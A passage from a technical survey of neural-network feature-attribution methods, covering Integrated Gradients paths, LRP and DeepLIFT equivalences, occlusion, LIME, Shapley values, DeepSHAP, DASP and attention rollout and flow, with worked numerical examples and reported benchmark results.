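The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth path, because the total change depends only on the endpoints, but how that change is divided among the features depends on the path. In the example network, if x2 rises from 0 to 1 before x1 rises from 0 to 2, the scores are (4, 1), which happen to match those of the z⁺ rule.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. They also claimed that the method is unique, but Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, reports that later work found counterexamples, and offers four other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. Axioms cannot guarantee, however, that the network behaves sensibly along the line. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a line between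 two physically possible states can pass through states with no physical meaning, where a model trained on realistic data may have unrealistic gradients.

Much recent work on Integrated Gradients therefore looks for better paths. On the straight line from a black image to a photograph, the broad shapes and the fine texture brighten at the same rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that the fine texture causes erratic gradients early on the path, which appear as speckle in the heatmap. Their path uses singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by how much each contributes. The path adds the strongest patterns first, which in photographs tend to be the broad shapes.

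To compare heatmaps, they added pixels in order of importance, removed them in the same order, and took the difference between the network's confidence in the two runs. With the network ResNet18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their method scored 0.34, compared with 0.16 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.10 for gradient × input. It scored higher than the nine other methods on ImageNet with each of three networks, and took only 16% longer than Integrated Gradients. On two smaller datasets, of pets and flowers, other path methods sometimes did better.

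The gains are substantial, but the networks are about a decade old, and the path is particularly suited to photographs. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to matching Integrated Gradients only with settings that made the path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues also note that their ordering is optimal for reconstructing the image, which does not guarantee faithful scores.

Other proposals vary the baseline or the kind of path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over many baselines placed along the line from the original baseline to the input, which gives more weight to gradients near the input. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a path through probability distributions over inputs instead of through single inputs.

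### FullGrad and Grad-CAM

FullGrad needs no baseline because it gives the biases scores of their own. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no other biases, so the completeness of gradient × input applies to the enlarged list of inputs:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j·∂f/∂b_j

For the saturated network at (1, 1), the whole output of 1 goes to the output neuron's bias, as under LRP-0. This attribution is exact, but a user learns nothing from it about the two inputs.

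In image networks, a convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a grid that FullGrad can display. The method takes absolute values, rescales each grid, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the grids. The resulting map has no signs and no longer sums to the output. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels each method ranked lowest, FullGrad's choices changed the output less than those of four other methods. But it did poorly at identifying which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, until they stopped taking absolute values. They advise users to choose the processing according to the evaluation metric that matters for their application.

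Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Each channel of that layer is a coarse grid, A_k, that records where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over all positions in the channel to get a weight w_k, and then combines the channels:

map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k·A_k)

Grad-CAM then enlarges this map to the size of the image. If h1 and h2 were two channels with a single position each, their weights would be 1 and 2, and the position would score 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Grad-CAM would not divide the 5 between x1 and x2, so it highlights regions rather than scoring individual features. Averaging the derivatives can also misplace credit when a channel raises the class score in one part of the image and lowers it in another. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own derivative.

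### Four methods as one backward pass

LRP-0, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give (6, −1) for the example network. Ancona and colleagues relate these methods to ordinary backpropagation, which follows every route from an input to the output, multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each route, and adds up the products. They prove that LRP-ε and the Rescale rule do the same with another number in place of each slope. In the table, φ is the nonlinear function, z is its input, and z₀ is the value of z when the network runs on the baseline.

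| Method | In place of the slope φ′(z) | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) itself | x |
| LRP-ε | φ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z₀)) / (z − z₀) | x − x′ |
| Integrated Gradients | φ′(z), with the finished gradient averaged over the line | x − x′ |

DeepLIFT averages the slope at each neuron separately and then multiplies the averages along each route, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes before averaging. The results generally differ, so DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients, but it needs just one backward pass.

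The proof for LRP goes layer by layer. Suppose that each neuron k in the upper layer has relevance R_k = a_k·c_k, its activation times some coefficient. This is true at the output, with a coefficient of 1, because LRP starts from the output itself. Write z_k for neuron k's weighted sum including its bias, so that a_k = φ(z_k). LRP-0 then gives neuron j in the layer below:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · a_k·c_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (φ(z_k)/z_k) · c_k

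This is again an activation times a coefficient, and the coefficients follow the chain rule with φ(z)/z in place of the slope. For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, since it is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative. The coefficients are therefore ordinary derivatives, and the score of input i is x_i·∂f/∂x_i.

The result also shows that the extreme shares of LRP-0 can be harmless. When x2 is 1.9, the shares from h2 are 20 and −19 times its relevance, but that relevance is only 0.2, so the inputs receive 4 and −3.8. Adding the relevance from h1 gives totals of 6 and −1.9, which equal the gradient × input values, 3·2 and −1·1.9.

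### When the agreement breaks down

Each equivalence has its own conditions. The table assumes a zero baseline for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

| Methods | They agree if | What breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε and gradient × input | all nonlinear functions are ReLUs, ε is negligible, and biases take their share of relevance | tanh, sigmoid or softplus; a large ε |
| LRP-ε and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | there are no biases, φ(0) = 0, and ε is negligible | biases; sigmoid or softplus |
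| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | f(αx) = α·f(x) for every positive α | biases; most normalisation; multiplicative gates |
| All four | the model is linear | the departures listed above |

The condition in the third row comes from *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021). Networks built from weights, ReLUs and the usual pooling layers meet this condition if they have no biases.

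In practice, biases strongly affect how closely gradient × input agrees with Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50, with and without biases. With biases, the two methods differed by 79%, 98% and 94% on average. Without them, the difference was at most 1.2%, which they attributed to the numerical approximation of the integral. LRP-0 still equals gradient × input in a ReLU network with biases, so it must differ from Integrated Gradients by the same amount. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, counting a result as correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions.

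Normalisation layers can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation subtracts stored averages from the activations, and these averages act as hidden biases, which Srinivas and Fleuret observe are often much larger than the explicit ones. Group normalisation rescales activations using their own mean and spread, so doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged. Sarpong and Commey list group normalisation and attention among the operations that break the link between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

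With other activation functions, φ(z)/z can be far from the slope. At z = 3, tanh has a slope of 0.01, but φ(z)/z is 0.33. This ratio is still the average slope between 0 and 3, so LRP-ε can agree with DeepLIFT for tanh. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its φ(z)/z is not an average slope. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues suspect that such large values explain why LRP-ε concentrated its scores on a few pixels in their sigmoid networks.

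Multiplicative gates cause a different failure. For y = x1·x2 at (2, 1), gradient × input gives (2, 2), which sums to twice the output, while Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1). DeepLIFT can lose completeness too, as Ancona and colleagues show with the function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), which rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at (2, 1). Their version of DeepLIFT gives (1, 1), which sums to 2, while Integrated Gradients gives (0.75, 0.25), which sums to 1.

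Ancona and colleagues' results do not cover LRP-αβ, LRP-γ, the z⁺ rule or DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule. Even for the bias-free example network, the z⁺ rule gave (4, 1), which differs from gradient × input. Since practitioners commonly use LRP-αβ or LRP-γ in convolutional layers, a typical LRP heatmap of a photograph is not gradient × input.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called Sensitivity-n to compare the methods where they disagree. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness.

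For the example network, n = 1 requires the single-removal scores, (4, −1). These sum to 3, but n = 2 requires a total of 5, so no pair of scores can meet both requirements. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only when the model is linear.

They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and group size, they picked 100 random groups of features and calculated the correlation between a group's total score and the change in output when they removed that group. Group sizes ranged from one feature to about 80% of the features, and they averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The models included small handwritten-digit networks with four activation functions, the larger image network Inception V3, and two film review classifiers.

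Removing one feature at a time predicted the effect of small groups best, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. DeepLIFT stayed close to Integrated Gradients except on the LSTM review classifier, which has multiplicative gates. On the other review classifier, which was very shallow, all the methods agreed and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every group size, so the model was probably adding up words and making little use of context. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

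Correlation is a lenient measure, because scores that are all twice too large would still correlate perfectly. Like every removal test, this one runs the network on altered inputs that may be unlike its training data.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as in a test by Ancona and colleagues on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of the digit, while a method that removes one pixel at a time did not. Background pixels could receive a score because their value was −1. Ancona and colleagues then deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. The single-removal order changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, after which the Integrated Gradients order was faster. They suggest that one background pixel hardly matters while its neighbours remain, but that deleting many together fills in the hole that makes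 the digit a zero.

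## What do perturbation methods measure, and where do they meet propagation?

Most perturbation methods need only the network's outputs for altered inputs, not its weights or derivatives. They therefore work on any model, including one available only through a web service.

Write x_S for the input that keeps the features in the set S and sets all the others to their baseline values. With the input (2, 1) and a zero baseline, the example network has four such inputs:

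```
nothing kept:   f(0, 0) = 0
only x1 kept:   f(2, 0) = 6
only x2 kept:   f(0, 1) = 1
both kept:      f(2, 1) = 5
```

Most of the methods below compute their scores from these four outputs. They disagree because they combine the outputs differently.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, scores a feature by the drop in output when its baseline value replaces it. With N for the set of all features, the formula is:

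a_i = f(x) − f(x_{N∖i})

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion for images in 2013, covering one patch at a time with a grey square. On the example network, occlusion gives (4, −1), which sums to 3 instead of 5.

The missing 2 comes from an interaction between the inputs. Alone, x1 adds 6 and x2 adds 1, but together they add 5 rather than 7, so the interaction contributes −2. Removing either input also removes the interaction, so occlusion includes the −2 in both scores, giving 6 − 2 = 4 for x1 and 1 − 2 = −1 for x2.

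An interaction between features can also reduce their scores to zero. In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), both inputs score zero at (1, 1) because removing only one doesn't change the output. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that perturbation methods can underestimate saturated features in this way.

Prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages over many replacement values b instead of using one baseline:

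a_i = f(x) − E_b[f(x with x_i = b)]

Suppose x2 is 0 in half of the data and 2 in the other half. The output is 6 when x2 = 0 and 4 when x2 = 2. The average is 5, so x2 scores 0. The user no longer has to pick a baseline, but a feature close to its usual value tends to score near 0.

### Masking many features at once

RISE keeps a random selection of features in each run. A feature's score is the average output over the runs that kept it:

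a_i = E[f(x_S) | i ∈ S]

If each input of the example network has an even chance of being kept, x1 scores (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 and x2 scores (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The output also averages 3 when x2 is absent, so its score doesn't mean that x2 raised the output. RISE scores can rank features, but they are not shares of the output.

Other methods search for one good mask. Deng and colleagues write the search as a minimisation over the set S of features to remove:

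S* = argmin_S f(x_{N∖S}) + λ₁·|S| + λ₂·R(S)

The first term favours removals that lower the output, the second keeps the set small, and R(S) penalises ragged or scattered masks. Without R(S), the best choice in the example network is to remove both inputs if λ₁ is below 1, only x1 if it is between 1 and 4, and neither if it is above 4. The result is a set rather than a list of contributions, and it depends on a penalty that the user chooses.

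In practice the mask takes values between 0 and 1, and software improves it step by step using gradients, so the method needs access to the network after all. The search can also stop at a mask that is only locally optimal.

### LIME

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. It creates masked copies of the input, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i·z_i, where z_i is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if not. The weights w_i are the scores. They minimise

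Σ_z π(z)·(f(x_z) − g(z))² + λ·Σ_i |w_i|

where x_z is the masked copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and λ pushes small scores to zero. For photographs, LIME groups pixels into patches of similar colour called superpixels and masks whole patches.

The choice of π matters even with two features. If all four copies of the example input count equally and λ is zero, the scores are (5, 0). If the weight halves with each removed feature, they are about (4.67, −0.33). As more of the weight goes to copies close to the original, the scores approach occlusion's (4, −1). The fitted model's prediction can differ from the network's output even at the input it explains. With equal weights, it predicts 5.5, while the network outputs 5.

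Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for choosing these weights heuristically. LIME also chooses the copies at random, so two runs on the same input can return different scores. Deng and colleagues list three later variants meant to stabilise the scores.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For attribution, the features are the members and the network's output is the earnings. With n features, the formula is:

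a_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖i} [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(x_{S∪i}) − f(x_S)]

The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average change over all orders in which the features could arrive:

```
x1 first:   x1 adds 6 − 0 = 6     x2 adds 5 − 6 = −1
x2 first:   x2 adds 1 − 0 = 1     x1 adds 5 − 1 =  4
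average:    x1 = 5                x2 = 0
```

The scores in each order sum to 5, so their averages do too. Averaging splits the interaction of −2 equally, giving x1 a score of 6 − 1 = 5 and x2 a score of 1 − 1 = 0. The zero for x2 is the average of a harmful and a helpful effect, but a reader could easily mistake it for no effect.

The rows for the two orders also match scores from earlier sections. LRP-0, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients all gave (6, −1), and the z⁺ rule gave (4, 1).

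Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, sets λ to zero and uses

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted model has to match the network at the baseline and at the input. In the example network this forces w₀ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 5. The other two sets have equal weight, so the regression minimises (6 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)², and the solution is (5, 0).

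*MASS* (2026), which uses the same linear regression, stresses that the scores are correct however strongly the features interact. The network doesn't have to be roughly linear, because the linear model is used only to compute the average.

### The cost compared with one backward pass

Propagation methods compute all the scores together, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the network and not directly on the number of features. The number of features usually has a large effect on how much computation perturbation methods need.

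| Method | Runs of the network for n features | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gradient × input | one forward and one backward pass | none |
| Occlusion | n + 1 | none |
| Prediction difference | 1 + n times the number of replacement values | if the values are sampled |
| RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | one per sampled mask, often thousands | yes |
| Optimised mask | one forward and one backward pass per step | depends on the starting mask |
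| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | none |

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes over 50,000 runs of the network. Removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes only 197 runs, but then all the pixels in a patch share one score.

Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute much sooner, at 20 to 25 features according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019). Grouping the features doesn't help enough for most images, and there is probably no general shortcut. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

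Sampling avoids the exponential computation. One approach adds the features in random orders and averages the resulting changes. In the example network, each order gives x2 either −1 or 1, so after K orders the typical error is 1/√K. With 100 orders the error is about 0.1, and halving it takes 400. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross needed about four hours to run this procedure to convergence on 50 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels.

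*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares the main sampling methods on tree models, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled mask with its opposite was the most accurate with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that concentrated their samples on the features with the most variable contributions did better. Those methods also slowed down least when Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect to the smallest dataset.

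Ancona, Öztireli and Gross found KernelSHAP less accurate than simple sampling on the handwritten digits and suspected that its linearity assumption was the cause. The argument in *MASS* makes that explanation unlikely. A more plausible cause is the noise from fitting 784 scores to a limited number of masks.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output for it may reveal little about how the network treats ordinary inputs. This objection applies to all the methods above but is especially serious for Shapley values, because most of their masks remove many features at once.

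A common variant, the marginal Shapley value, fills the gaps with values from real examples, but it can still produce unrealistic inputs, such as one that combines one patient's age of 75 with another patient's pregnancy. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the mixed inputs follow a different distribution from the real data whenever groups of features are statistically dependent.

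Suppose that in the training data for the example network, x2 is always half of x1 and neither is negative. The network y = 5·x2 would then give the same output as the example network on every real input, yet its Shapley values at (2, 1) are (0, 5) instead of (5, 0). The difference comes entirely from the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in real data.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The two networks compute different functions, and someone debugging them would want to know which input each one uses. Chen and colleagues defend marginal values for this purpose. For a user who wants to know what information a prediction rests on, behaviour on impossible inputs is mostly a distraction.

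#### Conditional values

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs by averaging the output only over inputs consistent with the features already known:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This average replaces f(x_S) in the Shapley formula. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way, but their approximations assumed independent features, which gives marginal values instead.

In the example where x2 is always half of x1, each input determines the other. Knowing either one is enough to predict the output of 5, so each input receives half of the difference between 5 and the average output. Both networks now get the same scores, so x1 gets half of the credit even in y = 5·x2, which never uses it.

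Chen and colleagues describe a real case of this, a mortality model that was not given body mass index. Body mass index still came out as important under conditional Shapley values, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model used. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on race or sex through other features, but it would mislead someone trying to repair the model.

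The malware paper proves two further drawbacks. If m features carry the same information and the model uses only one of them, that feature's score shrinks to 1/m of what it would otherwise be. An unused feature's score can also change from positive to negative when the dataset changes, even though the model stays the same. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) points out that conditional values can also run against the direction of cause and effect, because learning the value of an effect changes what one expects of its cause.

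Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Few people in a dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and even fewer match on several measurements. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the most similar training examples instead, but this requires a definition of similarity, and with many features even the nearest example may be quite different.

#### Inpainting and training with masks

For images, a generative model can fill the gap with plausible content, which is called inpainting. Chen and colleagues warn that it is difficult to check whether the generative model is accurate for every combination of missing features. Even a perfect generative model can hide a feature's contribution. If it redraws a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog, the output of the model being explained will hardly change, and the ear will get almost no credit.

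Another option is to train the network on masked inputs so that it learns to handle missing features. This requires control over the training, so it doesn't work for a network that is already trained. In that case, a user can train a second network to reproduce the first one's predictions from partial inputs. Chen and colleagues report that this is simpler and more accurate in practice than a generative model, but any error in the second network becomes an error in the explanation.

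These replies treat missing features more realistically, but they also make the scores depend less on the network's own formula and more on correlations in the data. People's preferences are unlikely to settle the choice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version of Shapley values that draws every missing feature independently, which makes unrealistic inputs even more common.

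### DeepSHAP: many baselines and DeepLIFT's rules

DeepSHAP approximates marginal Shapley values with a backward pass. Lundberg and Lee noticed that DeepLIFT resembles a Shapley calculation because its scores are complete relative to a baseline. They proposed computing Shapley values for the small components of a network and combining them with DeepLIFT's multipliers.

The early version used the average training example as its baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that this is wrong for non-linear models, where the output for an average input is generally not the average output. They run DeepLIFT once for each baseline b in a set D and average the scores:

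a_i = (1/|D|)·Σ_{b∈D} a_i(x, b)

This also reduces the bias against features that equal their baseline value. In photographs of black objects, dark pixels received almost no credit with a black baseline but a large share with 1,000 random training images as baselines. The choice of baselines also changes what the prediction is compared with. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death by comparing him with the general population, age and sex mattered a great deal. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more.

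DeepLIFT's two rules approximate the Shapley value to different degrees. At each neuron, the Rescale rule treats all the inputs as a single player and divides the result in proportion to their contributions to the sum. The RevealCancel rule uses two players, the positive inputs and the negative inputs. Its scores for the example network, (5, 0), are the exact Shapley values because each group at h2 contains one input. In a larger network, its scores would usually be approximate. Splitting the inputs into more groups would improve the approximation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

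Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one baseline. The example network is a counterexample because the usual version of DeepSHAP uses the Rescale rule, which gives (6, −1) for this network.

Working layer by layer causes a further error because the calculation treats hidden neurons as players that can be present or absent independently, although they share inputs and change together. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross point out that the chain rule, which combines derivatives across layers, does not hold in general for Shapley values.

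DeepSHAP's advantage is speed. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested it on a convolutional network that passed its features to a tree model to recognise handwritten zeros, and it ran about ten times faster than the sampling methods. When they deleted the highest- and lowest-scoring pixels, DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as a slower Shapley sampler. But its running time grows with the number of baselines, and more computing does not reduce its errors. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend it for debugging and finding leads to investigate, and suggest exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions where those are feasible.

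### Propagating distributions forward

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross designed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) to get closer to the true values without sampling. They start by grouping the sets in the Shapley formula by size:

a_i = (1/n)·Σ_k (E_k[f(x_{S∪i})] − E_k[f(x_S)])

Here k runs from 0 to n − 1, and E_k is the average over all sets of k features that exclude i. In the example network, x1 adds 6 when k = 0 and 4 when k = 1, which averages to 5.

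With many features, there are too many sets of each size to try. But a neuron in the first layer only adds up weighted inputs, and for a random set of k features this sum approximately follows a bell curve, with simple formulas for its mean and variance. DASP passes the means and variances forward through the network, using a formula for each type of layer, to get the mean output. It does this with and without feature i for each size k, and the score is the difference averaged over all sizes.

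Testing every size takes a number of runs proportional to n², and testing only K sizes reduces this to K·n. Each run takes about twice as much computation as a normal one, because it carries variances as well as means.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross tested DASP on three tasks. In the smallest, a network rated the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, and they could compute exact Shapley values by running it 262,144 times per patient. In the other two, networks classified DNA sequences and handwritten digits, and they estimated the reference values by extensive sampling. On all three tasks, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Sampling methods needed many more network runs to match it.

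The test measured how well DASP approximates Shapley values with a zero baseline, so it does not address the objection about unfamiliar inputs. DASP also introduces error by treating the inputs to each neuron as independent, an assumption that fails after the first layer because neurons there share inputs. More samples would eventually remove the error in a sampling estimate, but DASP's error would remain even if it tested every set size. Like LRP, DASP needs a suitable formula for each type of layer. It also requires at least one run per feature, while DeepLIFT with a single baseline gets all its scores from one backward pass.

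## Do attention-based methods form a family of their own?

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, the words or pieces of words into which the model splits a text. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and every attention layer updates that vector with information from the other tokens. The layer first computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j to get raw scores, and a function named softmax turns these into positive weights α_ij that add up to 1. The result for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

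u_i = Σ_j α_ij·v_j

A layer has several attention heads, and each one does this with its own weights.

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution because they are positive, they add up to 1, and the forward pass already computes them.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Each term of the sum has two factors, and the weight is only one of them. Suppose the values are single numbers, 0.1 for the first token and 5 for the second, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1:

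```
first token:    0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09
second token:   0.1 · 5   = 0.50
output:                     0.59
```

The second token supplies 85% of the output with 10% of the attention.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same mismatch in BERT, a widely used transformer for analysing text. They ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model and measured the length of each value vector after the head's output weights had transformed it. BERT gives large weights to the separator, a token that marks the end of a paragraph. But the larger the weight, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator contributed little. They take this to mean that a head attends to the separator when there is no information for it to collect from other tokens. If so, a heatmap of the raw weights would highlight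 the separator because the head was collecting no information.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention weights concerns older networks, which have a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network that reads the text word by word. Papers on these networks often displayed the weights as an explanation of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights did explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

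They first compared how attention, gradients and occlusion rank the words of a text. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with occlusion. Across all their datasets, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. On the film reviews, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into the vector at every position, so a large weight at the position of "waste" is not necessarily a large weight on that word.

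Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when a few words had most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum possible. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was identifying diabetes patients from hospital records. A few words decided the positive cases there, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

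Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the search. The network reduces all the words to a single number, and many sets of weights can produce the same number. If three words have values of 1, 2 and 3, for example, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give 2. The film reviews average 179 tokens, which gives the search a lot of freedom, and it runs separately for each review. It also sets the weights directly, whereas in the actual network a trained component computes them. Jain and Wallace had therefore not shown that any network would produce such weights.

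Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention weights moved less far than in the search. On film reviews, their average distance from the original weights was about 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69, with no loss of accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, retraining alone changed the weights considerably, which makes the alternatives found by the search less remarkable.

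Fixing all the attention weights as equal made little difference to some of the networks. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could not explain much there. On the diabetes records, it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter gave attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those of a second network trained to attend elsewhere. But on one of the four datasets, the second network's weights did just as well as the original's.

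Both sides accept that attention correlates weakly with gradients and occlusion in recurrent networks, and that a network can reach the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should concern anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention, but they maintain that the weights can still offer a plausible one. Their test with the simpler model is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a word can be useful to the simpler model without having driven the original model's prediction.

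*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. The remaining disagreement, however, is largely about what counts as an explanation. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) based its conclusion on how well attention displays help people understand a model, which is separate from faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a 2020 paper by Bastings and Filippova that asks why researchers worry about attention when other methods exist specifically to score inputs.

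### Rollout and flow

Transformers stack many attention layers, which makes the weights even harder to interpret. Above the first layer, the vector at each position already mixes several tokens, so a weight on the third position does not refer to the third token alone. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input.

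Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Row i of each matrix holds the weights with which token i collects information from every token, averaged over the heads. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so part of every vector passes straight through. Rollout allows for this by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix, as if half of the information stayed in place. Here are two layers with the same weights:

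```
attention in each layer:       averaged with the identity:
[0.6  0.4]                     [0.8  0.2]
[0.2  0.8]                     [0.1  0.9]

rollout over two layers:
[0.8  0.2]   [0.8  0.2]     [0.66  0.34]
[0.1  0.9] × [0.1  0.9]  =  [0.17  0.83]
```

According to the top row, 66% of the first token's final vector comes from the first input token and 34% from the second. Most of the 0.66 is information that stays at the first position through both layers (0.8·0.8 = 0.64). The rest passes through the second position (0.2·0.1 = 0.02). The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and it can change which token ranks first. Without the identity matrix, the top row would be (0.44, 0.56), and the second token would rank first.

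Attention flow treats the same averaged weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much each input token could send to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first input token can send 0.8 through the first position and 0.1 through the second, so it scores 0.9. The second input token scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The scores no longer add up to 1, because each token's score is calculated as if no other token were using the pipes. Flow is also much slower, with a running time that grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

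Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then compared raw attention, rollout and flow with occlusion scores on 2,000 sentences. For the last layer, the rank correlations were 0.29, 0.71 and 0.70, respectively. But raw attention in the first layer, where positions still correspond to tokens, reached 0.69. On a pretrained sentiment model, they compared the methods with gradients instead of occlusion, and none had a last-layer correlation above 0.14.

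Rollout has the same form as a propagation method. It starts with a total of 1 at the position the classifier reads and passes it down layer by layer, with the averaged attention weights as the fractions M_jk. The fractions leaving each position add up to 1, so rollout satisfies conservation, but the conserved quantity is not the score of any class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout is not class-specific, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, both classes would get the same heatmap. Rollout also cannot produce negative scores, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on the method, therefore describes its results as propagation through attention rather than the exact evolution of the transformer's vectors.

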